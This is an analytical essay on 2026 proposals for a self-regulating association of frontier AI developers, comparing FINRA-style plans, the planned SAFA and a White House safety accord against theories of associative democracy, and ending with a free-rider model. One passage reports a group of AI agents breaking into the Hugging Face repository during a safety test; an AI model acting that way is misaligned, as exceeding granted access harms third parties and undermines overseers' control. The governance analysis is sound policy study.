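# Associative democracy and a self-governing association of frontier AI developers: what the record of trade associations suggests

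## The proposals for a shared body of frontier AI developers

In 2026, several leading artificial intelligence companies, a few US officials and a law student made similar proposals for a shared body of the firms building the most powerful AI models. The body would write safety standards for all its members and ensure that their models were tested. The proposals differ on the role of the state. Under some, Congress would create the body and a federal agency would oversee it. The version that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning by September would have no government oversight.

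Other industries already have bodies that police their own members. Since the 1930s, American stockbrokers have worked under rules that their own organizations write and a federal agency oversees. The companies that run the electricity grid and the nuclear plants have similar bodies. Associative democracy, or associationalism, is the theory that self-governing associations should carry out many public tasks, under public standards and alongside elected government. An industry body of this kind could fit the theory, provided it answers to the public as well as to its member firms.

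### The basic terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic clearly qualify, but there is disagreement about which other companies do. The definition matters because a firm that meets it bears the cost of the rules and probably gets a vote on them. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, sets out some of the options. The European Union's AI Act uses a minimum amount of training compute (the calculation that goes into making a model), while a white paper from Anthropic proposes financial tests for the firm as a whole. Thomas would begin with compute and let a government agency adjust the boundary later.

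A *trade association* is an organization of firms in one industry that acts for them jointly. It typically lobbies, shares information and perhaps publishes a code of good practice, and a member that dislikes the code can ignore it or resign. A *self-regulatory organization*, or SRO, is a private body that writes rules for its industry and enforces them. Some SROs work under a *supervisor*, a government agency that can approve, change or override their rules and decisions.

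Nearly every proposal of 2026 is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American SRO for stockbrokers. A brokerage firm must join it to trade securities. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, puts its membership at more than 3,000 firms and its budget at $1.3 billion, which comes entirely from industry fees and is almost as large as the budget of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate suspected violations. Penalties range from fines and repayment of customers to suspension and a permanent bar from the business. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

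FINRA's power over its members comes from *statutory backing*, meaning a law that makes membership compulsory, gives the association's rules legal force, or, as in FINRA's case, does both. A broker that resigned over a rule would have to stop trading, whereas a company can leave an ordinary trade association and stay in business.

The persistent worry about such bodies is *capture*, in which a regulator comes to favour the interests of those it regulates. Government agencies suffer from it too, but people suspect an SRO of it more readily because the industry funds it and sits on its board. The AI proposals have faced this suspicion from the start.

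### From the Frontier Model Forum to a FINRA for AI

Frontier developers already have a trade association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in July 2023. According to 李's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Forum's aims already included frontier safety and common industry standards. By April 2026, Thomas writes, every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. The Forum coordinates risk management among its members, but it has no legal backing, membership is voluntary, and no agency oversees it.

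Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published a plan to supply the missing parts on April 29, 2026. He argues that a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers, and may then lose the investors whose money pays for the computing power behind its next model. Thomas points to Anthropic, which had dropped a safety guarantee for new releases, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and to OpenAI, which had cut the time it spent testing models before release. If no firm can stay competitive while being careful alone, a rule has to bind all of them at once, so his plan makes membership compulsory.

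That much would justify ordinary regulation by an agency, but Thomas gives two further reasons for letting the firms write the rules. First, the companies hold the knowledge a regulator needs (what data went into a model, how the company trained it, what its internal tests found), and government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret it. Second, the technology moves faster than legislation, so rules written for one generation of models need substantial revision for the next. He adds that the harms may be irreversible, so lawsuits after the event would be of little use and checks before release are necessary.

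Under the April plan, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require companies above certain thresholds to join an SRO. The agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as that SRO, and fees from the labs would fund it. The SRO would cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, serious cyberattacks on infrastructure, and AI systems acting on their own in threatening ways. It would not cover job losses or copyright. In Thomas's example, a lab builds a model that scores above a set threshold on the Forum's test of biological risk. The lab must then run specified further tests and submit the results before it can release the model. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the lab, with the force of federal law. If the Forum did not act, the agency could itself sue to suspend the model, provided Congress had given it that power.

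The argument from competition seems to be the strongest part of the case, but it applies only to members, because a lab in another country that stays outside the rules is still a competitor. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, where FINRA has thousands, and he concedes that this concentrates power in a few firms with a great deal of political influence. He answers that a dozen firms are also much easier to watch, and notes that Bernie Madoff could hide his fraud among thousands of broker-dealers.

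Over the following months the US government took a more improvised approach. After Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company switch it off, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Thomas thinks the episode is why both developers and officials began to want a standing institution. This is plausible, although he had already been arguing for one for some months.

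In June Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance. Google's paper adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO". According to Thomas, Google wanted the body's rules to cover foreign models as well as American ones, and envisioned a reciprocal system in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognizes other countries' approvals. OpenAI's paper put more weight on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models.

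Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, brought the idea to a much wider audience. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) dates his proposal to July 14. According to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), the leading labs would fund the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and members of the open-source community. The body would devise the benchmarks for deciding which models count as "frontier" and test those models, working with government agencies and laboratories where national security was involved. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the system could become mandatory for any model distributed in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

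People who seldom agree approved of the idea. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Musk thought it a good starting point. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, who generally opposed anything resembling a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation. Their shared approval may mean that the plan is a good compromise, or that it does not yet require much of anyone. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, was closer to the second reading. He accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise timetable for making the system compulsory, along with independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

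Others criticized the model itself. Kahn collects complaints against FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of serving the brokerages that fund it ahead of the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no high-risk firms "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although public records suggested at least 13 candidates. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it has some interest in finding FINRA lax, but a count of zero reflects poorly on FINRA regardless. Kahn thinks FINRA might not be the best model, but might be the closest thing available under the current administration.

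Days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent frontier AI regulator, modeled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC, and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Kahn says the SEC was chosen because no other federal agency has explicit authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. That seems too strong, since Thomas describes the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervising the organization that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. The SEC still has far more experience than anyone else in supervising such bodies, though it has no comparable experience in testing whether software could help someone build a biological weapon.

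Thomas published a revised design on July 30. In April he had wanted a new agency as supervisor, a board seat for every member firm, and fees from the labs. Now he would form the supervisor out of CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department, have member firms elect a minority of the board, and replace the labs' fees with a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that no developer could use its contribution as leverage. He still thought legislation essential, because without a statute nobody can compel a firm to join, and rival companies that agree on common rules risk breaking antitrust law. As a stopgap, he suggested that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability, and that federal agencies could then buy only from companies that kept to standards CAISI had approved.

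CAISI was unstable that summer. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months in the post. The administration had earlier replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Kahn reports a belief that the centre had lost influence in a struggle within the administration over which departments should lead on AI. Any plan that makes a federal office the supervisor is exposed to this kind of instability.

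### The stalled order and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI announced on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, from the technology news site The Information, cited people familiar with the plan and reported that the three companies meant to go ahead on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

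The companies first sought a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the draft failed because it lacked support inside the Trump administration. 李 gives more weight to public opposition from two chief executives, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both are summarizing The Information's report, so their explanations are probably complementary. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government got further involved, so SAFA's lack of a federal supervisor was at least as much the government's choice as the companies'.

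Two events had also increased the pressure for a shared body. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a widely used repository of open-source AI code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for some control over the pace of frontier development.

The plan gave SAFA four jobs:

- supporting tests of models by outside parties before release;
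- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turning the labs' earlier voluntary promises into definite standards of practice;
- certifying the independent auditors who examine models and labs.

It was undecided whether SAFA would also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, and some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up. They wanted SAFA to add to CAISI's tests, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work.

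The names circulating for chief or chair included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026. 金融界 reports that the three companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. For scientific adviser, the group had discussed Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of the people on the list had not yet heard from the group, so the list is better evidence of what sort of body the companies wanted than of who would run it. They seem to have wanted public figures whom both parties could trust and researchers known for worrying about risk.

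Stan notes that the reports did not specify what SAFA could do to a company that broke its standards. The rules of membership were also unsettled. SAFA would write the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation, but the planners expected Meta and many open-source developers to fall outside the first round, though a sufficiently capable model could bring them in later. A common safety standard that begins without Meta would leave the race Thomas describes largely unchanged. Some in the industry also feared that three large firms would set the terms of entry for competitors who had no part in writing them, especially open-source developers. One person who had taken part in the Frontier Model Forum's work was sceptical of the whole exercise, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organization.

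At the end of September, SAFA was a plan with a provisional name and a target date. Its founders had not published a list of its members or of the powers it would have.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On September 29, five days after the news of SAFA, President Trump met the heads of the large AI companies at the White House, and the meeting produced a signed agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI of any kind. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both list Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories.

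The two-page text commits each company to four layers of control over its frontier models. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board of directors oversees the other three layers and receives reports from them.

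Most of those mechanisms operate inside the company. The New York Times reported the same day, in Duball's summary, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, which gives some reason to doubt how effective internal checks can be. An internal team can find a problem and still be overruled on whether to delay. Much therefore depends on the outside auditor, but the agreement does not specify who would judge whether an auditor is competent or independent. SAFA's plan to certify auditors could fill that gap if SAFA is established and the signatories accept its certificates, but three of the six signatories were not among SAFA's planners.

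The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which is the closest the document comes to creating a shared body. The agreement creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse. Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law, but Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse.

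*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the commitment as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, with questions still unanswered. But Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. In early October Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority. It therefore could not act as a supervisor the way the SEC does for FINRA.

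### The proposals compared

The plans of Thomas, Google, Hassabis and Bessent all rely on a federal agency backing the industry's body. SAFA, as reported, has no government oversight and no statute, so it would have to bind its members through reputation, pressure from other members, or fear of stricter rules. In that respect it is closer to the Frontier Model Forum than to FINRA, whatever its planners took from FINRA's design. The president signed the Joint Commitment, but it has no more legal force than SAFA would have.

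The table sets the plans side by side. A dash marks a point that the accounts by Thomas, Kahn and 李 do not cover.

| Plan | Voluntary or compulsory | Who pays | Who governs | Who tests | Government supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April 2026 | Compulsory, by statute | The labs, through fees | A board with one seat per firm plus independent directors | The labs, under the SRO's rules; the SRO or outside auditors check | A new agency |
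| Google's "FARO", June 2026 | — | — | An SRO on FINRA's pattern | — | Federal, agency not named |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Voluntary at first, possibly compulsory later | The leading labs | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | The body itself, with government help on national security | Federal, agency not named |
| Bessent plan, July 2026 | — | — | An independent body on FINRA's pattern | — | The SEC |
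| Thomas, July 2026 | Compulsory, by statute | Companies that sell computing power, through a levy | A board with an independent majority | The SRO's own staff | An agency formed from part of CAISI |
| SAFA, September 2026 | Voluntary; membership rules undecided | — | A chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, not yet chosen | Outside testers; its own role undecided | None |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Voluntary | No shared body to fund | Each company's board, through an independent committee | Internal teams and an external auditor | None |

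## What associative democracy asks of a self-governing association

The plans of 2026 differ mainly on who must join, who pays and who supervises. Political theorists have argued over the same choices for decades, usually for trade unions, health insurers or dairies. Associationalism began in the early nineteenth century as a middle way between free-market capitalism and state socialism. It declined from the 1920s, as states became more centralized, and returned late in the century as a programme of reform. Paul Hirst wanted voluntary associations of citizens to run public services. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers wanted the state to help build the right kinds of association. Wolfgang Streeck and Philippe Schmitter studied industries whose associations already regulated their own members, and their work is the closest to the AI proposals.

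### Hirst and the voluntary association

Paul Hirst was a British social theorist who died in 2003. His short summary of the theory, *Renewing democracy through associations* (2002), on openDemocracy, has four core propositions:

1. Self-governing voluntary associations should take over as many social activities as possible.
2. The state would then be simpler, and elected government would work better.
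3. Wherever possible, such associations should replace hierarchical corporate power, so that the people a decision affects have a say in it.
4. For many essential services, such as health, education and welfare, associations should provide the service and receive public money for doing so.

Hirst separates paying for a service from providing it because a government that runs a hospital also has to hold it to account, and the two roles conflict. Under his scheme, the state would decide what every citizen could claim and how much to spend on it. Non-profit associations would compete to provide the service. Each would receive public money in proportion to its membership, if it admitted anyone and honoured the basic entitlement. For health care, he proposed a small number of competing mutual insurers. Citizens would get a tax credit for their basic contributions, the poor would get help with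 their subscriptions, and anyone could switch funds at regular intervals.

The right to switch matters at least as much as the right to vote. Hirst gives members *voice*, which means speaking and voting inside the association, and *exit*, which means leaving it for another. He expected that many members would not give the time to voice, and that changing the board of a large organization would be difficult. Exit takes much less effort. If a clique takes over an association, members can leave and presumably take their share of the public money with them. Complaints from those who stay then have more effect, because the leaders can see the membership falling. This assumes that switching is easy and that there is another association to join.

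Hirst had seen members' voice fail in British building societies, which were mutual lenders owned by their savers and borrowers. From the late 1980s, managers who wanted private-sector salaries and small investors who wanted a share of the reserves together turned many societies into ordinary companies. Members had votes throughout, but Hirst thought these checked managers less than a stock market would have. He concluded that such institutions need legal protection to survive.

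He was also wary of loose networks, which tend to benefit insiders and leave outsiders with no redress. Associations need rules that outsiders can understand and a way to make members comply. Denmark's cooperative dairies, he argues, would have failed if they had not found ways to monitor milk quality, because a careless farmer could have profited from the other farmers' efforts.

Associative democracy leaves the state with substantial powers. Chartist's *Paul Hirst*, an extract from his book *Associative Democracy* (1994), describes associations that run their own affairs under "minimum but non-optional standards", which protect individuals from unfair authority and group pressure. An association that takes public money must answer to the body that provides it. Associations cannot take over matters that concern everyone, including defence, some police powers, and some environmental and public-health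 measures. An elected legislature and independent courts would have authority over the whole system. Hirst also made an exception for emergencies, such as an ecological crisis severe enough to require rationing. A rule meant to stop an AI model from helping someone build a biological weapon is closer to defence and public health than to running a school, so it is uncertain whether Hirst would have left it to an association.

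### Cohen, Rogers and the uses of policy

Hirst accepted that associations seldom arise spontaneously and that public policy has to favour them. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen and social scientist Joel Rogers put this point at the centre of their theory. Their *Associations and Democracy* (1993) is about "secondary" associations, meaning groups other than families, firms and the state. They worry about faction in James Madison's sense from the *Federalist Papers*, an organized minority that uses government for its own ends. But a country's laws and subsidies partly determine which groups it has, so a government that dislikes the existing groups can try to change them. Cohen and Rogers point to regional economies in Italy and Denmark, where the institutions that firms relied on needed state policy and did not simply grow out of trade or local culture.

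In *Civil society meets the state*, the political economist Lucio Baccaro (2005) gives a fuller account of how this would work, beginning with the reasons for involving associations in regulation. Associations know their members' problems in detail and can watch them more closely than a central agency can. This helps most where monitoring from outside is expensive, where the government can set a target but the means of meeting it vary from case to case, or where the subject is so complicated that even the goals are hard to state. Frontier AI arguably meets all three conditions, and Thomas makes much the same case for letting AI companies write their own rules.

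But organized groups do not represent people equally. The poor organize less than the rich, and people with scattered interests, such as consumers, organize less than producers. Cohen and Rogers therefore want the state to pay to organize the people whom existing groups leave out, and to favour *encompassing* groups, a term from the economist Mancur Olson. An encompassing group has such a broad membership that the damage it does falls on its own members, so it cannot ignore that damage as a narrow group can ignore damage to outsiders. A small group also qualifies if its membership resembles the wider population. The state could encourage narrow groups to merge, and could require groups to be internally democratic.

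An association of every frontier developer in the world would still be narrow in this sense, because if a member's model helped to cause an epidemic, nearly all of the victims would be outsiders. Compulsory membership would stop one lab from undercutting another on safety, but it would not make the labs as a group weigh the interests of outsiders unless they expected a disaster to damage the whole industry.

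Cohen and Rogers also want the associations to *deliberate*. Participants must offer reasons that the others could accept, so it is not enough to say that a proposal would suit their own members. In bargaining, by contrast, each side pushes for what benefits it and may threaten to walk away. Baccaro notes that deliberation matters most for decisions with long-term effects, because people who do not yet exist cannot bargain for themselves. He doubts that real groups deliberate often. In Ireland, he found that unions, employers and community organizations all favoured subsidized child care but reached no agreement. The unions wanted tax deductions, while the community organizations, whose members had little taxable income, wanted lump-sum payments.

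The state would still define the goals, set minimum standards and require associations to publish comparable data, so that weak performers could learn from better ones. It would step in if self-regulation clearly failed. Cohen and Rogers cite the US Job Training Partnership Act as a warning. The federal programme relied on business-led councils, and critics said it was not accountable enough to public needs. Because Cohen and Rogers want to respect people's freedom of association, they propose reforming existing practice rather than passing a law that would dictate how groups organize.

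Cohen and Rogers (1995) later made their argument the centre of a book, *Associations and Democracy*, which includes replies from critics and addresses several dangers. A group with a formal role in government may lose its independence and become a tool of social control. Official recognition may make permanent a group's false claim to speak for a whole constituency. Representing people by interest, rather than by place as elections do, may also divide the public further. In his reply in the book, the sociologist Claus Offe doubted that representative institutions are as malleable as the proposal requires. Thomas's April plan risks making one group's claim to representation permanent, because official recognition would give the founders of the Frontier Model Forum a head start that later groups could not easily overcome.

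### Private interest government

Streeck and Schmitter (1985) began from what business associations were already doing. Their book *Private interest government* collected studies from ten Western industrialized countries on industries such as advertising, accountancy and dairy farming. They used the title phrase for an association that regulates its own members for a public purpose, with the state's permission and help.

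A companion article of the same year sets out the mechanism most fully. Streeck and Schmitter (2015), in its Polish translation, *Wspólnota, rynek, państwo*, start from three familiar sources of social order: the solidarity of communities, competition in markets and command by the state. To these they add bargaining between organized groups that recognize each other's standing. While economic liberals count on individual self-interest and communitarians on altruism, private interest government relies on the self-interest of an organized group. It can work where the group's interest overlaps with the public's, as it does for dairies, which all lose if customers stop trusting milk. Streeck and Schmitter think such an overlap is more common than people suppose, and that its extent depends partly on how the association is built and what it negotiates with the state.

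In the usual account, an industry and a government agency first disagree over whether the state should regulate. If the state looks able and ready to do so, the industry gains an interest in preventing direct control. This interest can be strong enough that the industry makes other concessions and offers to discipline its own members. The agency may accept, giving up some control in exchange for rules that cost less to enforce and work better. The association's staff are closer to the firms than officials are and can adapt a rule to an unusual case. The firms may also resent a rule less if their own representatives negotiated it.

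In return the association gains *public status*, a share in the state's power to make and enforce binding decisions. The state may grant this status openly, as in Austria, where businesses must join chambers of commerce, or almost invisibly. Even if a standards body has voluntary members and no powers of its own, its standards are binding in practice if courts use them to decide who is liable for an accident. The standards of a voluntary AI body such as SAFA could conceivably become binding in this way without a statute, but only if a court accepted them as a measure of reasonable care.

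All of this depends on the threat that the state will regulate the industry itself. Streeck and Schmitter compare this threat to the sword of Damocles and insist that negotiation would be impossible without it. If an industry captures the agency that was supposed to threaten it, only ordinary lobbying remains. Private interest government therefore needs a strong state, whose officials can design the association, monitor it and, if it fails, regulate the industry themselves. A government that hands over a task because it does not know how to do it is in a weak bargaining position from the start. This is awkward for the AI plans, because one of the main arguments for them is that the government cannot hire people who understand the models.

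The leaders of such an association must satisfy both its members and the state, two demands that Streeck's work calls the *logic of membership* and the *logic of influence*. To keep their members, leaders must defend what the members want, and competition pushes firms to want as much freedom as possible. To influence the state, leaders must show that they can make their members obey. When members and officials disagree, leaders lose either their credibility with officials or their members' cooperation, depending on which side they take. Compulsory membership only eases this problem, because firms that cannot resign can still refuse to sit on committees or support the association's policies.

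The arrangement can also collapse if members defect under market pressure, voters elect a party that wants to abolish it, officials decide they have given away too much, or judges rule that its agreements break antitrust law. Streeck and Schmitter admit that the bargains are usually informal and secret, and that the formulas for weighing one interest against another can be arbitrary. They describe a serious deficit of legitimacy. Groups too loosely organized to take part have particular reason to complain.

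Schmitter later proposed his own remedy, which Baccaro cites as a possible way to fund groups whose members are poor. Associations could apply for semi-public status, with rights and duties set out in a public charter. Every citizen would pay the same small compulsory contribution and use a voucher to assign it to the recognized associations they preferred. The associations would depend on the public for part of their income, and a group of poor people could raise as much per head as a group of rich ones. Thomas's levy on sellers of computing power has a similar aim, but it would fund only the industry's own body, whereas Schmitter's vouchers could also fund an organization of the people whom AI puts at risk.

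### Five requirements

These theories suggest five requirements for any association that regulates its own members in the public's name:

1. The association should include everyone whose conduct its rules are meant to govern, and its conditions of entry should be public, so that existing members cannot shut out a newcomer.
2. It should be clear whether a member can leave and which rules apply to it afterwards. Members who cannot leave need votes and information good enough to discipline the leadership from inside.
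3. People outside the industry who bear the risk should have organized representation, and money to pay for it.
4. The state should guarantee minimum standards, give the association enough authority to enforce its rules, and keep the ability to take over.
5. The association should answer to a public authority, such as a legislature, an agency or a court, as well as to its members.

Hirst treats members' being able to leave easily as the main protection against bad leaders, but Streeck and Schmitter hold that a private interest government cannot arise where the state strictly protects the right not to belong. They disagree less than it seems, because they have different kinds of members in mind.

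### An association of firms

The members of the associations Hirst describes are individuals, and a patient who leaves a bad insurer does little harm to anyone else. The members of a frontier AI association would be companies, and a company that resigned to avoid a safety test would protect itself by putting other people at risk. The right to leave disciplines the leaders of a mutual insurer, but it would undermine an association of labs unless the labs could move only to another body with equally strict rules.

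Hirst also wanted associations to replace hierarchical corporate power, because most people work for organizations that do not consult them and buy from companies they cannot influence. He complained that shareholders sell their shares instead of voting them, that non-executive directors are weak and auditors compliant, and that employees and customers have no political rights in a company. A body made up of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would change none of this. Managers would choose the delegates, and an engineer or a user would have no more say than before. The Joint Commitment depends even more heavily on corporate hierarchy, since it relies on the kinds of auditor and director that Hirst distrusted.

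Hirst hoped that mutuals and small businesses would give people an alternative to large companies, which he did not expect to reform directly because he thought their managers had too much influence. In frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is probably the open-source developers, whose models people can run without depending on a large lab. If SAFA's terms of entry shut them out, the association would strengthen the kind of corporate power that Hirst wanted associations to displace.

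An AI body of this kind is therefore closer to private interest government than to anything in Hirst, which raises the question of how much public power it would have. Streeck and Kenworthy (2005), in *Theories and practices of neocorporatism*, distinguish political systems by how the state treats organized groups. Under *pluralism*, the state tolerates them as long as they only lobby and claim no right to make binding decisions. Under *neocorporatism*, the modern democratic form of corporatism, it shares public authority with them. The Frontier Model Forum fits the pluralist description, while Thomas's statutory body would clearly be neocorporatist. SAFA would fall somewhere between, because it would set standards without public authority.

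SAFA also partly fits the theory's account of how such bodies begin. The export controls of that summer had given the labs good reason to fear improvised intervention, but by September the government was leaving the matter to the industry. In Streeck and Schmitter's account, a state that says it would rather not regulate gives up much of its bargaining power. The labs might still follow SAFA's rules out of conviction, or from fear of what a later government would do. Both motives carry some weight, but it would be hard to base an inspection system on them.

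### The case for corporatism

The contrast with Hirst is arguably too sharp, because corporatism is itself a form of associative democracy, and it has been put into practice. Schmitter (1974) defined it as an arrangement that links the organized interests of civil society to the state's decision-making. Under it, a few recognized associations take on public tasks, and in exchange they moderate their demands with the general interest in mind. That is a large part of what associationalists want. Much of the theory's pluralist branch, which relies on many competing voluntary groups, has never been tried, whereas in the 1980s Streeck and Schmitter cited Austria, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany as countries where strong associations settled conflicts and steadied public policy.

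Baccaro finds the assumptions of corporatism less appealing than those of associative democracy, but his evidence supports the reply. Many real examples of associative democracy grew out of corporatist arrangements and still have a corporatist core. In Ireland, a partnership that began in 1987 brought together the government, employers, unions and farmers. During the 1990s it added organizations of women, the unemployed, disabled people, Travellers and many others, and extended its agenda from wages to housing, poverty and child care. Baccaro judged that the original core, which controlled wage increases, worked well. The newer groups seemed to contribute little. They fought to join every negotiation, including some on subjects where they had no clear competence, and umbrella bodies brought long lists of demands because they had to win something for each of their constituents.

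The Irish case offers some support for a small AI body with a narrow agenda, because it suggests that a few well-organized parties with one well-defined problem can achieve more than a large assembly. Thomas's plan to cover only catastrophic dangers follows similar reasoning. But the core group that worked in Ireland included employers and unions, which had opposed interests and neither of which could set wages alone. A body of frontier developers would have only one side. It would resemble Irish employers meeting on their own to decide what wages were reasonable, which few people would have called social partnership.

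Defenders could answer that associations of dairies or accountants also lacked an organized opponent, and that the state filled that role. This is fair, but it makes the arrangement depend entirely on the state's supervision. A board with independent directors, as in Thomas's July design, would help if those directors answered to a constituency of their own. Independent experts acceptable to the labs would be a weaker substitute.

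### Oligarchy, entrenched interests and unequal power

Critics of associative democracy have raised many objections, and its defenders have taken them seriously. Veit Bader, who wrote *Associative Democracy and the Crises of Representative Democracies* (2024) with Marcel Maussen, treats them as problems of institutional design that depend on the particular setting. This approach is sensible, but some settings are much less favourable to associative democracy than others.

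The oldest objection is that every organization ends up under the control of its officers. Teubner (1993), in *The "State" of Private Networks*, describes an election to the works council (the employees' elected body) at the German carmaker Daimler-Benz. An opposition group had formed inside the metalworkers' union, IG Metall, and after a long fight the union drew up a list of candidates that excluded all of its members. The dissidents then formed a coalition with workers outside the union. They had failed to get their way inside the union, and could continue only because the election was open to people who were not on its list.

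Streeck and Schmitter accept that officers pursue their own interests, but they think the association's scope, structure and resources matter more. This is probably right for frontier AI. The association would have perhaps a dozen members, each with far more money and experts than the association itself, so its staff would be unlikely to dominate them. The two or three largest firms would be much more likely to dominate the staff and the smaller members. One vote per firm would limit this, though a lab that supplied most of the technical knowledge would have influence well beyond its vote.

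Official recognition also makes existing interests hard to remove. Cohen and Rogers hoped that groups would form around a problem and disband once they had solved it. Baccaro considers this unrealistic because it is easy to admit a group to policy-making but very hard to remove it later. The risk is greater in an industry that changes quickly. A board whose seats reflect the leading labs of 2026 could still be writing the rules after other companies or technical methods had overtaken those labs.

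Unequal power may be the hardest objection to meet. South Africa's National Economic Development and Labour Council, created by a 1995 statute, reserved one of its four chambers for community organizations, including those of women, young people and the disabled. Some of these organizations could not pay their telephone bills, let alone consult their members. In 1996 the government adopted its main economic strategy without taking it to the council. Baccaro reports that business and labour later also negotiated on their own, through a separate body. So the weaker groups had seats on the council, but the stronger parties could bypass it when a subject was important enough.

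Frontier developers can do the same. Streeck has asked why a group that already gets its way would give up its freedom for a formal role in making policy. Six of the largest AI companies settled the terms of the Joint Commitment directly with the president. A lab with such access can treat a shared association as one channel among several, and use it only when the association is likely to decide in its favor.

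## Whether firms must belong

A lab that can settle matters directly with the president may see little reason to join a shared body. SAFA's planners expected to start without Meta, while Thomas's plan would use a statute to force Meta to join. The usual argument for compulsory membership is the *free-rider problem*. A firm benefits from its competitors' precautions whether or not it takes any itself, so it can leave the expense to them.

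### The free-rider problem in numbers

In an example with invented numbers, an industry has five equal firms, and complying with a safety standard costs each of them 10. Each firm that complies lowers the industry's expected loss from accidents, lawsuits and public anger by 20. The five firms share that saving equally, so each receives 4.

A firm that complies therefore gives up 10 and gets back 4. Complying leaves it 6 worse off whatever the other four do, so it defects. Yet if all five comply, each receives 20 and gives up 10, so each is 10 better off than if nobody had complied. A lone defector does better still, because it receives 16 from the other four's compliance and gives up nothing, while they gain only 6 each.

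A penalty can reverse this. The chance of detection multiplied by the fine has to exceed 6. If the association catches one violation in four, the fine must be more than 24, and if it catches one in ten, more than 60. In general, a firm complies when

p × F > c − B/n

where p is the chance of detection, F the fine, c the cost of complying, B the saving to the whole industry from one firm's compliance, and n the number of firms. The number of firms affects how tempting it is to defect, but not how much they all gain by complying.

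| Number of firms | What a firm gets back from its own compliance | Expected penalty must exceed | Gain per firm if all comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 1.67 | 8.33 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.007 | 9.993 | 10 |

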